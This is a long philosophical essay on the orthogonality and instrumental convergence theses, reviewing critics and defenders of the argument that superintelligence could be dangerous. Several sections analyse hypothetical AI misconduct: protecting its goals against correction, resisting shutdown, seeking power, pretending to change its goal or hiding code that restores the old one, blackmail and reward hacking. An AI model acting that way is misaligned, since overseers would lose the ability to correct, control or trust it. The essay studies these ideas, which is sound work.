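Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of intelligence throughout would make one of the premises false. If both premises concern general intelligence, a superintelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, as people can, so it is no longer credible that it could have just any goal. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the superintelligence resembles a chess program, which plays superbly but knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to step outside the game and notice that it needs electricity, or that its opponent has weaknesses it could exploit. Müller and Cannon think a dangerous machine would have to be less like a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and more like a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

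Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories about dangerous AI, such a machine can realise that it won't win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't realise that it ought to keep its promises or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it could realise the former but not the latter, and they suspect that the limit is arbitrary.

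The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, but would not necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude, for instance, that the moon is made of green cheese. He adds that for an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means winning fewer games. If killing all humans did not affect its results, such an agent would be right to reject the claim that doing so has negative utility.

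That last step seems unnecessary, because Müller and Cannon don't measure utility in games of Go. The machine could agree that killing everyone would cause terrible suffering, and even that it would be wrong, and still kill them to win. The orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent can want and doesn't limit what it can think about. So both premises can refer to general intelligence, unless reflecting on a goal tends to change it.

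### Whether reflection gives a reason to change

Müller and Cannon consider four reasons a superintelligence might not change its goals and conduct through reflection. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They think experience counts against all four, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

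Häggström agrees with them that a superintelligence couldn't be unable to reflect on its goals, because that would contradict the definition of a superintelligence. He also rules out an agent that revises its goals without acting on the new ones, because he defines an AI's goals as whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would reflect constantly on its instrumental goals and at least sometimes on its final goal, though how often might depend on its design. But he doesn't think this would normally lead it to adopt a new final goal.

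His reason is that comparing goals requires a standard. If something makes the paperclip machine evaluate whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, its standard will still be its current goal of maximising paperclips. It will therefore switch only if it expects switching to produce more paperclips, and usually switching would produce fewer.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the machine, reads its code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to far more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. In Bostrom's less dramatic cases, an agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it, or delete part of a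 goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. In all these cases the agent changes its goal because doing so serves the old one, and nothing guarantees that the new goal will be less harmful.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine with the goal of maximising paperclips couldn't judge that goal by some more fundamental standard and give it up. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have had a different goal all along, which was to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a simple, stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

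The human evidence isn't as clear as Müller and Cannon suggest. They say that a person brought up to maximise paperclips could reflect on that goal and give it up. Surely so, but such a person would also want friends, comfort and respect, and would notice how badly paperclips served those wants. Häggström suspects that people change their aims so easily partly because they don't know what their final goals are, if they have any. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that an AI's final goal might be more like our drives for food and oxygen, which he says people don't revise. The comparison isn't perfect, since hunger strikers at least overrule one of those drives, though they do it for the sake of something else they care about.

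Reflection therefore seems to give an agent a reason to change a goal only by connecting it to something the agent already cares about. A machine with a single, sharply defined goal doesn't care about anything else. A machine with many vague or conflicting goals might change a lot as it thought them through. The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that this would tend to make it ethical, but the result could still depend on what it originally cared about. Müller and Cannon have shown that the argument for danger depends heavily on the kind of goal a superintelligence would have, but they haven't shown that the argument is invalid. They acknowledge that they may be mistaken, and they also think that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

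### Moral knowledge

Moral truth might move even a machine with a single goal. The argument for this has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

If all three premises are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Philosophers call the first moral realism and the third moral internalism. Häggström doubts the combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but he concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning about the paperclip machine.

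The premises have respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists hold a weaker version of the view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

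Dung grants the strong version anyway and argues that it still doesn't make a superintelligence safe. He considers amoralists, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but has no inclination to behave ethically. Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist but deny that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what her papers recommend. On their view, she may be using "ought" without fully meaning it. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and doesn't predict how clever beings will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that its judgement wasn't genuine.

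Dung seems right about this. If a sincere moral judgement requires motivation, then the second premise isn't only about intelligence, because a machine can know moral truths in the relevant sense only if it already has moral motivation. The argument was supposed to prove that the machine would have this motivation. A defender could insist that a machine without moral motivation lacks moral knowledge, so it doesn't exceed us in every field and isn't strictly a superintelligence. But a machine that failed to meet the definition only because it lacked moral knowledge could still outwit us, and its makers would still need a way to control it.

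A perfectly moral superintelligence also might not do what its makers intended. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2014 book, which considers what would happen if morality required producing as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on this would convert all the matter it could, including our brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests that if we could choose the machine's values, we might keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let it convert the other hundred billion galaxies. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they don't advocate that view.

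### Possible goals and likely goals

Dung also discusses a more modest suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a system that became superintelligent would normally acquire moral abilities on the way, and it would be hard to remove them without damaging its other abilities. Dung again replies that moral abilities aren't moral goals. He also notes that Railton's suggestion doesn't strictly contradict the orthogonality thesis, because an unlikely combination of intelligence and goals can still be possible.

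The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any motivation. The second is that a highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have any one set of motivations as any other. The first doesn't imply the second, just as you can't infer how many marbles in a bag are black from the fact that it could contain a black one.

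Armstrong argues for the claim about possibility by spelling out what someone who denies it would have to believe. They would have to believe that there is some goal G for which a highly motivated human society couldn't design an efficient agent, even with a million years and enormous resources. They would also have to believe that nobody could build an "Oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone did build one, a human-level AI with goal G could ask it which of the AI's options would best achieve G, and the two together would amount to a superintelligence with goal G.

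These arguments make a good case that superintelligences with harmful goals could exist. But Armstrong aims them mostly at the view that every superintelligence people could design would end up with one of a few goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that critics can make a much weaker claim. Armstrong himself says his arguments are weaker against the view that large categories of goals are out of reach. He also suggested to Häggström an intermediate possibility, that a superintelligence's goal keeps shifting until it reaches one of a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they would still have to make sure the machine started out heading for a good goal.

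The control problem is coherent as long as a superintelligence with harmful goals could exist, because it then makes sense to ask how to avoid building one or how to control it. Loosemore's charge that such a machine would contradict itself was also about possibility, as is Malík's fourth premise, that an intellect of any level can have any final goal. To show that the danger is serious, Bostrom and others must also show that harmful goals are reasonably likely, which the orthogonality thesis can't do. They don't need to show that all goals are equally likely. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they have to work on the goals separately.

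Dung looks for evidence in reinforcement learning, where developers train a system to maximise a reward. He says they can do this with almost any reward function, even a silly one. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by circling endlessly, and greater skill only makes a system better at collecting the points. Dung suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal. This may be too simple, because the goal a system acquires can differ from the one specified. He leaves open whether training on an arbitrary reward could also produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence. If it couldn't, those abilities would put some limits on the system's goals.

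### Values learned together with knowledge

The cyberneticist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to large language models. In living organisms, he says, knowledge and values evolved together. To an animal, a bitter taste is both a sign that food may be poisonous and a reason to spit it out. The animal needs such values to direct its attention and couldn't cope without them. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, far too many to examine. Deciding what is relevant without checking everything is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem.

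Heylighen thinks language models avoid this problem because they learn knowledge and values together from human writing. A model continues a text with words that would plausibly come next. If the text begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong", because that is what people write. If someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will draw on what it has learned about materials and machinery. Heylighen puts the probability that it would propose using human flesh at zero.

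This is a good reason to doubt that all goals are equally likely. A system that learns from billions of human documents starts with goals much closer to ours than randomly chosen ones would be, and Bostrom's paperclip machine had no such start. But "zero" is too strong, because what counts as a plausible continuation depends on the text, and a murder plot is plausible in a thriller. Heylighen describes a model that tries to save a user's job by finding incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. He expects safeguards to prevent anything so blatant, but he acknowledges that someone could still get round them.

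The argument also depends on how developers currently build these systems, and they could use other methods. Heylighen considers a developer who forces a language model to maximise a single measure and ignore everything else. He thinks this would be a bad idea, partly because it would encourage reward hacking, in which a system scores well by means that defeat the purpose of the score. He is giving a reason not to build such a system, which assumes that somebody could build one.

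He does make one argument against the possibility of a dangerous machine with a single goal. He says that a machine that judged everything by one goal would face the frame problem again, because it couldn't calculate how every possible sequence of events would affect that goal. It would therefore never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. In his example, a paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites, rust and software bugs.

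This shows that an intelligent machine needs some way of telling what is relevant, but that needn't be a set of moral values. Chess programs face the same enormous number of sequences, yet they beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of them. They do this by judging which positions are likely to lead to a win. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn what usually matters for making paperclips. It wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles, just as a human engineer doesn't need one to build a factory. The real world is much less predictable than a chessboard, so the comparison doesn't prove that such a machine could become superintelligent, but it removes Heylighen's reason for thinking it couldn't.

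Even if intelligence always came with values, those values might not be good. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he traces wars, coups and the ambitions of dictators to the drive for dominance it produced. Intelligence and values developed together in humans too. He expects AI to be different because developers select it for being useful to people. That may well make harmful goals less likely, but the result depends on how people select and train the systems, and high intelligence alone wouldn't ensure it.

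## Whether a superintelligence would have one fixed final goal

Malík's third premise is that a superintelligence will have one final goal because it is an AI. This matters a lot because a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to give up that goal, while one with many vague goals might revise them considerably as it thought them over.

Malík traces this premise to how programmers work. They decide what problem a program should solve and then define its utility function to match. He thinks Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence will come from a project like this and keep the goal its programmers gave it.

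A single utility function can cover several values. For example, it can give each outcome one number by adding up scores for health, friendship and knowledge. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, cite a basic theorem of economics that a utility function can represent any rational agent's preferences. That includes someone with a hundred interests, provided she trades them off consistently. "One final goal" can therefore mean having one consistent ranking of outcomes, which is a modest assumption, or valuing only one kind of thing, such as paperclips, which is a much stronger assumption.

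In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom claims that a superintelligence could have a single final goal, not that it would. He says we can easily conceive of an AI whose "sole fundamental goal" is to count grains of sand, but when he argues in general terms, he mostly writes of an agent's "final goals", in the plural. He adds that a simple goal like sand-counting would be easier to build than human-like values. That was more plausible when people expected programmers to write goals by hand. If Heylighen is right that language models learn values together with knowledge, a pure sand-counter might now be harder to build. Showing that a superintelligence would care about more than one thing would rule out Bostrom's most famous example, but it would not refute either of his two theses.

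### Why an agent would protect its goals

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The reason covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something useful. It also applies only to goals about the future, so a machine that just wants to finish tonight's calculation has little reason to care what it will want tomorrow. The argument doesn't require a single final goal, because an agent with several has a reason to protect all of them.

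Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving its goals matters even more than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, as long as another copy with the same goals keeps running. But if someone edits the goals in every copy, nothing is left to pursue the old ones. This complicates the control problem, because designers would want to edit a bad goal.

Bostrom lists four kinds of exception. An agent might change a goal to win other agents' trust or to save storage, as the previous section described. It might also change a goal to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. Finally, it might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. People who don't particularly like children do something similar when they decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake.

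Miller and his co-authors illustrate the exception about trust with a story and some informal game theory, not with an actual machine. A paperclip maximiser reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but they would know that it would break the promise once it stopped fearing them. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires. Later it divides the weight equally among paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity. After these changes, it realises that the programmers may suspect a pretence, so it makes its code easier for them to check. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is able to.

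A made-up example shows how a machine could gain by changing its goal. Suppose Alice's help is worth ten paperclips to the machine, and giving her the reward it promised would use up three. Once she has helped, the machine would only lose by rewarding her, so she expects to get nothing and refuses to help. If the machine visibly rewrites its goal so that breaking its word would be worse for it than losing three paperclips, she helps, and it ends up seven paperclips ahead.

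Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change. The machine must expect the change to advance its old goal, it must care how other agents will treat it, and they must be able to observe its goal at least partly. A machine that quickly became the most powerful agent would not meet the second condition and would probably keep its original goal. A weaker machine would do even better, if it could, by pretending to change or by hiding a virus in its code that later restored the old goal. People could therefore rely on this mechanism only while they still had some power over the machine and could read its goals reliably. If they could do that, they would already have solved much of the control problem.

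The mechanism doesn't always lead to kindness either. Miller and colleagues argue that if many equally matched AIs competed for scarce resources, each would have to give up nearly everything it cared about to survive. They present all this as a counterexample to the strong orthogonality thesis that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. It doesn't refute the weaker thesis that each combination is possible in some environment.

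### Whether a goal can stand alone

Malík's objection is more basic than the claim that agents sometimes have reasons to change. He thinks nobody could understand a goal except among other goals. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A utility function tells the machine what is relevant, so it acts as a model of the world that its programmers hand over.
2. Programmers can't list everything that might become relevant, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued against early AI research.
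3. People cope because they have many goals. None of these has a privileged position, and people judge each one in the light of the rest and of what other people want.
4. A general intelligence would need a similar context. Even if its architecture gave it one final goal, it could begin to interpret that goal only within this wider setting.
5. So a superintelligence couldn't follow just one final goal, and its motives couldn't be very different from ours.

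The first step conflates two parts of the expected-utility formula. The probabilities P represent the machine's model of the world, while U ranks the outcomes. A machine that learns can keep improving P without its programmers listing anything. The second step is therefore a good objection against programs that rely on hand-written facts, but a weaker one against systems that learn.

The fourth step is more plausible. To know what a paperclip is, a machine probably has to know about paper, offices and why people want to keep pages together. But it can know about those purposes without sharing them. To understand why a medieval king went on crusade, a historian has to understand many of his other aims, but she doesn't have to share them. Malík needs a further argument that an agent can understand a web of goals only by having such a web itself. He looks for it in embodiment, the idea that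 an intelligent agent must have a body with its own needs.

He is right that people don't have a single final goal, but that doesn't show that other kinds of intelligence must lack one too.

### Whether learning changes a goal

Häggström (2019), who sides with Bostrom, tests the two theses in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. The framework is also named after the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued for convergent instrumental goals before Bostrom did. Häggström considers four lines of attack, including self-reference, moral realism (covered in the previous section), and the messiness of human motives. As an example of self-reference, a machine whose only goal was to stop having that goal would have every reason to abandon it.

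The remaining challenge comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. Suppose designers tell a machine to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It encourages churchgoing for a while and then discovers that there are no souls. It has no reason to want a different goal, but its old one refers to something that doesn't exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that an agent might have to translate its goal into new terms when its basic picture of the world changes, but he doesn't say what would make one translation correct. Häggström judges the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thinks they call for some caution about predictions based on the two theses.

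Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, goes further and argues against what he calls the finality argument, that a rational agent will never change its final goal because it has no higher goal to justify the change. He concedes that the obvious objections don't settle the matter. For example, people change direction in life, but a defender can reply that they never had a well-defined final goal. He objects that the finality argument treats what an agent wants as separate from what it believes. He argues that an agent has to define its goal in terms of its understanding of the world, so its understanding of the goal will probably change as it learns. He thinks that whether the agent still finds the goal valid also depends on its understanding.

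The claim about meaning seems right, and goal-content integrity doesn't refute it. A machine can't protect its goal from a better understanding of the words in it, because it needs that understanding to know what it is protecting. But a change in meaning can be small. People wanted gold long before chemists discovered what it was. The discovery helped them better tell gold from other yellow metals, and they still wanted gold.

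The claim about validity is harder to defend because, as Häggström points out, comparing goals requires a standard. Some apparent changes of goal aren't changes. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI whose utility function favors one outcome if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. The AI would behave very differently after seeing a proof, but its utility function would stay the same.

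Totschnig may also be reading human habits into machines. Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2022) objects that he still uses AI as a "projection screen for human self-images", which is a fair warning. We revise our aims as we learn about the world, but we are the only general intelligence we know well, so it is hard to say which of our habits every intelligent agent would share.

If Totschnig is right, though, the result is not obviously reassuring. He points out that the finality argument gives reason for hope as well as fear, since a machine that never changed its goal would pursue a bad one relentlessly but would also keep a good one. If machines revise their goals, designers can't count on them to keep the good ones. Totschnig still sees a danger, which he regards as political, and he asks what confidence we could have that such a machine would choose to respect human beings.

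### What "maximise paperclips" leaves open

Steve Petersen is more hopeful about where this kind of revision would lead. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) starts from the fact that the paperclip machine's instruction is far from complete. The instruction leaves open whether staples count as paperclips, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, snaps when used, or exists only in a computer simulation. Most importantly, it leaves open whether an object still counts if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more such objects. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine becomes much less threatening.

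Programmers could answer only some of these questions in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn the rest of its goal. He calls the difficulty with this Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

His solution is that a reasoner can fill in a vague aim by choosing the version that best coheres with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide this choice but too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a machine whose goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to resolve the conflict somehow.

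He then argues in stages that coherence leads to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. His example of an agent that fails to do this is Hortense, whom the philosopher Sharon Street invented as a version of Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. Software that can copy and alter itself has no clear line between a future self and a separate successor, so the machine must seek coherence with its successors as well.

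Petersen adds that the same connection also runs backwards, to the machine's designers. The machine will see that its designers' goals set it on its course, and it will fill in the details of its instruction in a way that continues those goals. If told to make paperclips, it will therefore make useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist, her goals are connected with other people's, and there is no sharp point at which those connections stop. So the machine ends up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, which he thinks plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

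The backward step looks weakest. A daughter may learn that her parents had her so someone would take over the farm. That explains a lot about her upbringing, but it doesn't give her a reason to want the farm. The machine could likewise recognise where its goal came from without treating its designers' wishes as part of that goal. Coherence alone wouldn't make it adopt those wishes. Petersen more or less accepts this when he cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering.

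The machine might also fill the gaps in its goal less thoughtfully. If a trained classifier determines what counts as a paperclip, it will classify even tiny or unusable clips, and the results may have nothing to do with what anyone intended. Hibbard's exchange with Yudkowsky about smiley faces concerned a case like this.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he admits that his argument might fail for simple goals. If designers could specify a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, the machine would have little left to work out about its goal, and "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that the paperclip story is inevitable, but it doesn't justify expecting machines to become ethical on their own.

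### Whether many goals would be safer

Even if the critics are right that a superintelligence would care about many things, it would be safer only if those things included enough of what people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a machine whose goal covers several of the things people care about but omits at least one, when all of these things compete for limited resources. They worked out the conditions under which pursuing such an incomplete goal without limit pushes people's welfare below any given level.

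In a simpler example, a machine has 100 units of resources to divide among three goods. The true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The machine's goal leaves out the third good.

| Division | Goods 1, 2 and 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Best for people | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 17.3 |
| Best by the incomplete goal | 50, 50, 0 | 14.1 |

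The machine gives the third good nothing because it could use each unit on something that raises its score, not because it is hostile to that good.

In this example, people lose less than a fifth of the value, because having plenty of the first two goods partly makes up for lacking the third. If the goods are more like food, water and air, multiplying the three amounts is a better measure. The equal division then scores about 37,000 and the machine's division scores zero. A longer list of goals doesn't necessarily help. With ten goods and the square-root measure, omitting one reduces the value by only about 5 per cent, but if people need all ten, omitting one is still fatal.

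Including a good imprecisely is much better than leaving it out. If the machine counted the third good at half its proper weight, it would give that good about 11 units, and the true value would be 16.7, close to the best possible. This is a point in favour of machines with many human-like concerns, but it depends on diminishing returns. In the earlier paperclip table, where each paperclip added as much as the last, even a large weight on human values made no difference.

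Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can get better results if they keep correcting the goal as the machine works. This depends on the machine accepting the corrections, which a machine that protects its goals would have a reason to refuse.

### How an unintended goal could cost humans control

Designers routinely correct faulty programs, so a wrong goal isn't enough by itself to cause a loss of control. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to explain why a superintelligence would be different. Omohundro called the aims that agents with different goals would share "basic drives", which appear unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people feel no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because failing to would interfere with almost everything else they want.

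He thinks even a modest goal could lead a machine to seek resources without limit. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can't be completely certain that it counted them correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Another check would make it slightly more certain, and more resources would allow more checks. If checking has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do, it never stops. Designers who anticipated this problem could perhaps prevent it by making each check lower the machine's score.

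The control problem arises because people could get in the way of the machine's goal. Designers who discovered that the machine had the wrong goal would try to change the goal or switch the machine off, so, like the paperclip counter, it has a reason to behave well only while they can do so. Bostrom's example is a machine that calculates decimals of pi and cooperates with people until it expects to get more decimals by destroying them.

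Bostrom qualifies the thesis. A machine that lacks the technology to gather resources easily may find that more resources aren't worth the effort, and one that faces equally powerful rivals may have to leave them alone. Knowing that a machine has a reason to seek something also doesn't tell us how it will pursue that thing.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis some formal support in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an environment as a network of states linked by choices, and asked which choices are best under most ways of assigning rewards to the states. Suppose a machine can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards are random and independent, each of the four states is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best three times out of four. Their proof uses this kind of symmetry,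 since swapping the rewards in cases where shutdown is best produces at least as many cases where staying on is best.

The example also depends on describing shutdown as a single outcome. The world carries on after a machine is off, and the machine could care which of many things happens next. The theorem also concerns agents that choose optimally, and it counts reward functions but does not establish which ones training would produce. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges.

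The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory in a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, later published as "Instrumental Divergence". He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

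An agent with random preferences tends to avoid chance, as a choice between three buttons illustrates. Two buttons each produce a definite outcome, and the third tosses a coin between two other outcomes. If the agent values each outcome at random between 0 and 1, the coin button is the best choice only about 29 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 35 per cent. The coin button's value is the average of two values, so it tends to be nearer the middle and is less often the highest.

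Gallow's second tendency supports goal-content integrity, and his third resembles Turner's result. But he found no tendency towards anything else on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation or acquiring resources. He concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support Bostrom's view that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

This is a strong objection to the idea that almost any goal would make a machine seek power, but it is less damaging to a narrower claim about the goals people are likely to give machines. A random desire is equally likely to be for any possible arrangement of the world, and owning more steel doesn't help bring about most of those arrangements. Developers don't choose goals at random. A company that trains a machine to run its factories for years has chosen a goal that more materials and fewer interruptions will nearly always help. The company would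 also intend the machine to respect certain limits, but those restrain it only if they become part of the goal it acquires. Researchers can partly measure whether trained models have stable goals at all.

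## How different from human minds a superintelligence could be

Malík's objection to a single final goal rests on a broader claim, that any general intelligence would have to resemble ours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe almost the reverse. Bostrom pictures all possible minds as points in a space, where human minds form "a small and fairly tight cluster". He gives the example of the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. If their brains lay side by side, you might not be able to tell which was whose, and under a microscope you would see the same types of neuron arranged in the same layers. He thinks the two seem very different to us only because we judge difference by the range of people we know.

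Yudkowsky calls this space "mind design space". The idea goes back at least to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as software and argues that there are infinitely many. Yudkowsky has suggested that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share some of the molecular machinery in their cells.

He also argues from the number of possible minds. Even if we count only minds that can be described completely in a trillion bits, there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion of them. A claim that all of these minds do something therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. This makes it very risky to claim that every sufficiently intelligent machine would respect human life.

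Like the orthogonality thesis, this argument is about which minds are possible, and it provides little evidence about which ones people will build. To predict what a superintelligence would be like, we need to know something about how people would build it.

### Mistaking machines for people

Yudkowsky warns against anthropomorphism, the habit of assuming that other minds work like ours. His example is the old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed the insect would too, despite its completely different evolutionary history. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even stranger than an evolved alien. The alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of these for its own sake.

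Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also warn against the opposite mistake, assuming that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. They call this "mechanomorphism" in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1989 the chess player Garry Kasparov said that no computer would ever beat him, because computers lacked intuition and imagination. Deep Blue beat him in a match in 1997. It judged positions crudely and had no passion for chess. A human player without intuition or ambition would have been hopeless, but Deep Blue searched so far ahead that some of its moves struck Kasparov as inspired.

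Bostrom allows that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, though he warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Whether a machine has humanlike motives therefore depends more on how it acquires them than on what it is made of.

### Architecture, concepts and motives

"Radically different" can describe a mind's architecture (how it is built and processes information), its concepts (the categories it uses to sort the world), or its motives. These can vary separately, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

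The comparison of Arendt's brain with Hill's is about architecture. A nurse's brain and a murderer's would also look much alike, so a similar architecture doesn't guarantee similar motives. Bostrom grants in a footnote that differences that look small can be "functionally profound". A different architecture doesn't guarantee different motives either, since a silicon machine could in principle want just what a nurse wants.

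A difference in concepts would cause trouble even if the machine's motives were perfectly friendly. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* with a series of imaginary memoirs from a world where ants have made human beings serve them. In one memoir, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease because the ants have no concept of it, and a plague destroys the colonies. In another, people may study anything but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They identify a deadly fungus and lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug.

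Giving people more freedom creates a different danger. They get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed enormous numbers of anteaters to kill and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden anteater farms in advance, since nobody could explain to them what a farm is. Conitzer thinks a superintelligence would probably have options that fit our concepts just as badly. The analogy may exaggerate the gap, because people can learn new concepts from a patient teacher and ants can't. But the problem it describes would remain even if everyone agreed the machine meant well.

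In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) think that human values combine motives we share with other mammals, human cognition and several thousand years of social history. Attachment, anger, playfulness and the pain of loss come from the mammalian part. An AI might reason as well as a person without any of these. They therefore distinguish anthropomorphic bias, the mistake of assuming that an arbitrary AI will be like us, from anthropomorphic design, the effort to build one that is. On their account, a machine could have human-like motives, but its designers would have to ensure that it did.

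The argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous depends more on its motives differing from ours than on any other difference. A human dictator, for example, has an ordinary human brain and ordinary concepts, and is dangerous because of what he wants.

### The ontological bet

Malík thinks that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have made an "ontological bet", meaning that their argument depends on the existence of something they can't confirm. He compares them to theists, who bet both that a higher being exists and that it has exactly the powers people expect of a god. An ordinary AI engineer bets only that artificial intelligence is possible, and such an intelligence might turn out to be just like ours. The control problem arises, he says, only if one also bets that a superintelligence would be radically unlike us and have one final goal.

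Malík suspects a familiar comparison with flight has encouraged the bet. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds, so perhaps they can build intelligence without copying people. He replies that aeroplanes and birds must both obey the laws of aerodynamics. Intelligence presumably has laws too, and we don't know them yet. Some minds we seem able to imagine may therefore be impossible, like an aircraft that stays up without pushing any air down.

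This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats imagining a mind as proof that someone could build it. It has little force against someone who claims only that such a mind might be possible, and that can be reason enough to prepare, just as a city can sensibly plan for a flood that may never come. Malík is also speculating when he says that the unknown laws of intelligence would keep every general intelligence fairly close to ours. Laws can allow very different designs, as the laws of aerodynamics allow hummingbirds, helicopters and airships.

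The argument for a control problem assumes that a superintelligence would differ from human minds. That would be a strong assumption if the machine had to have alien concepts, an alien architecture and a single goal. It is much weaker if the machine's motives only have to differ from ours enough to cause serious conflict, since people's motives sometimes differ that much from one another.

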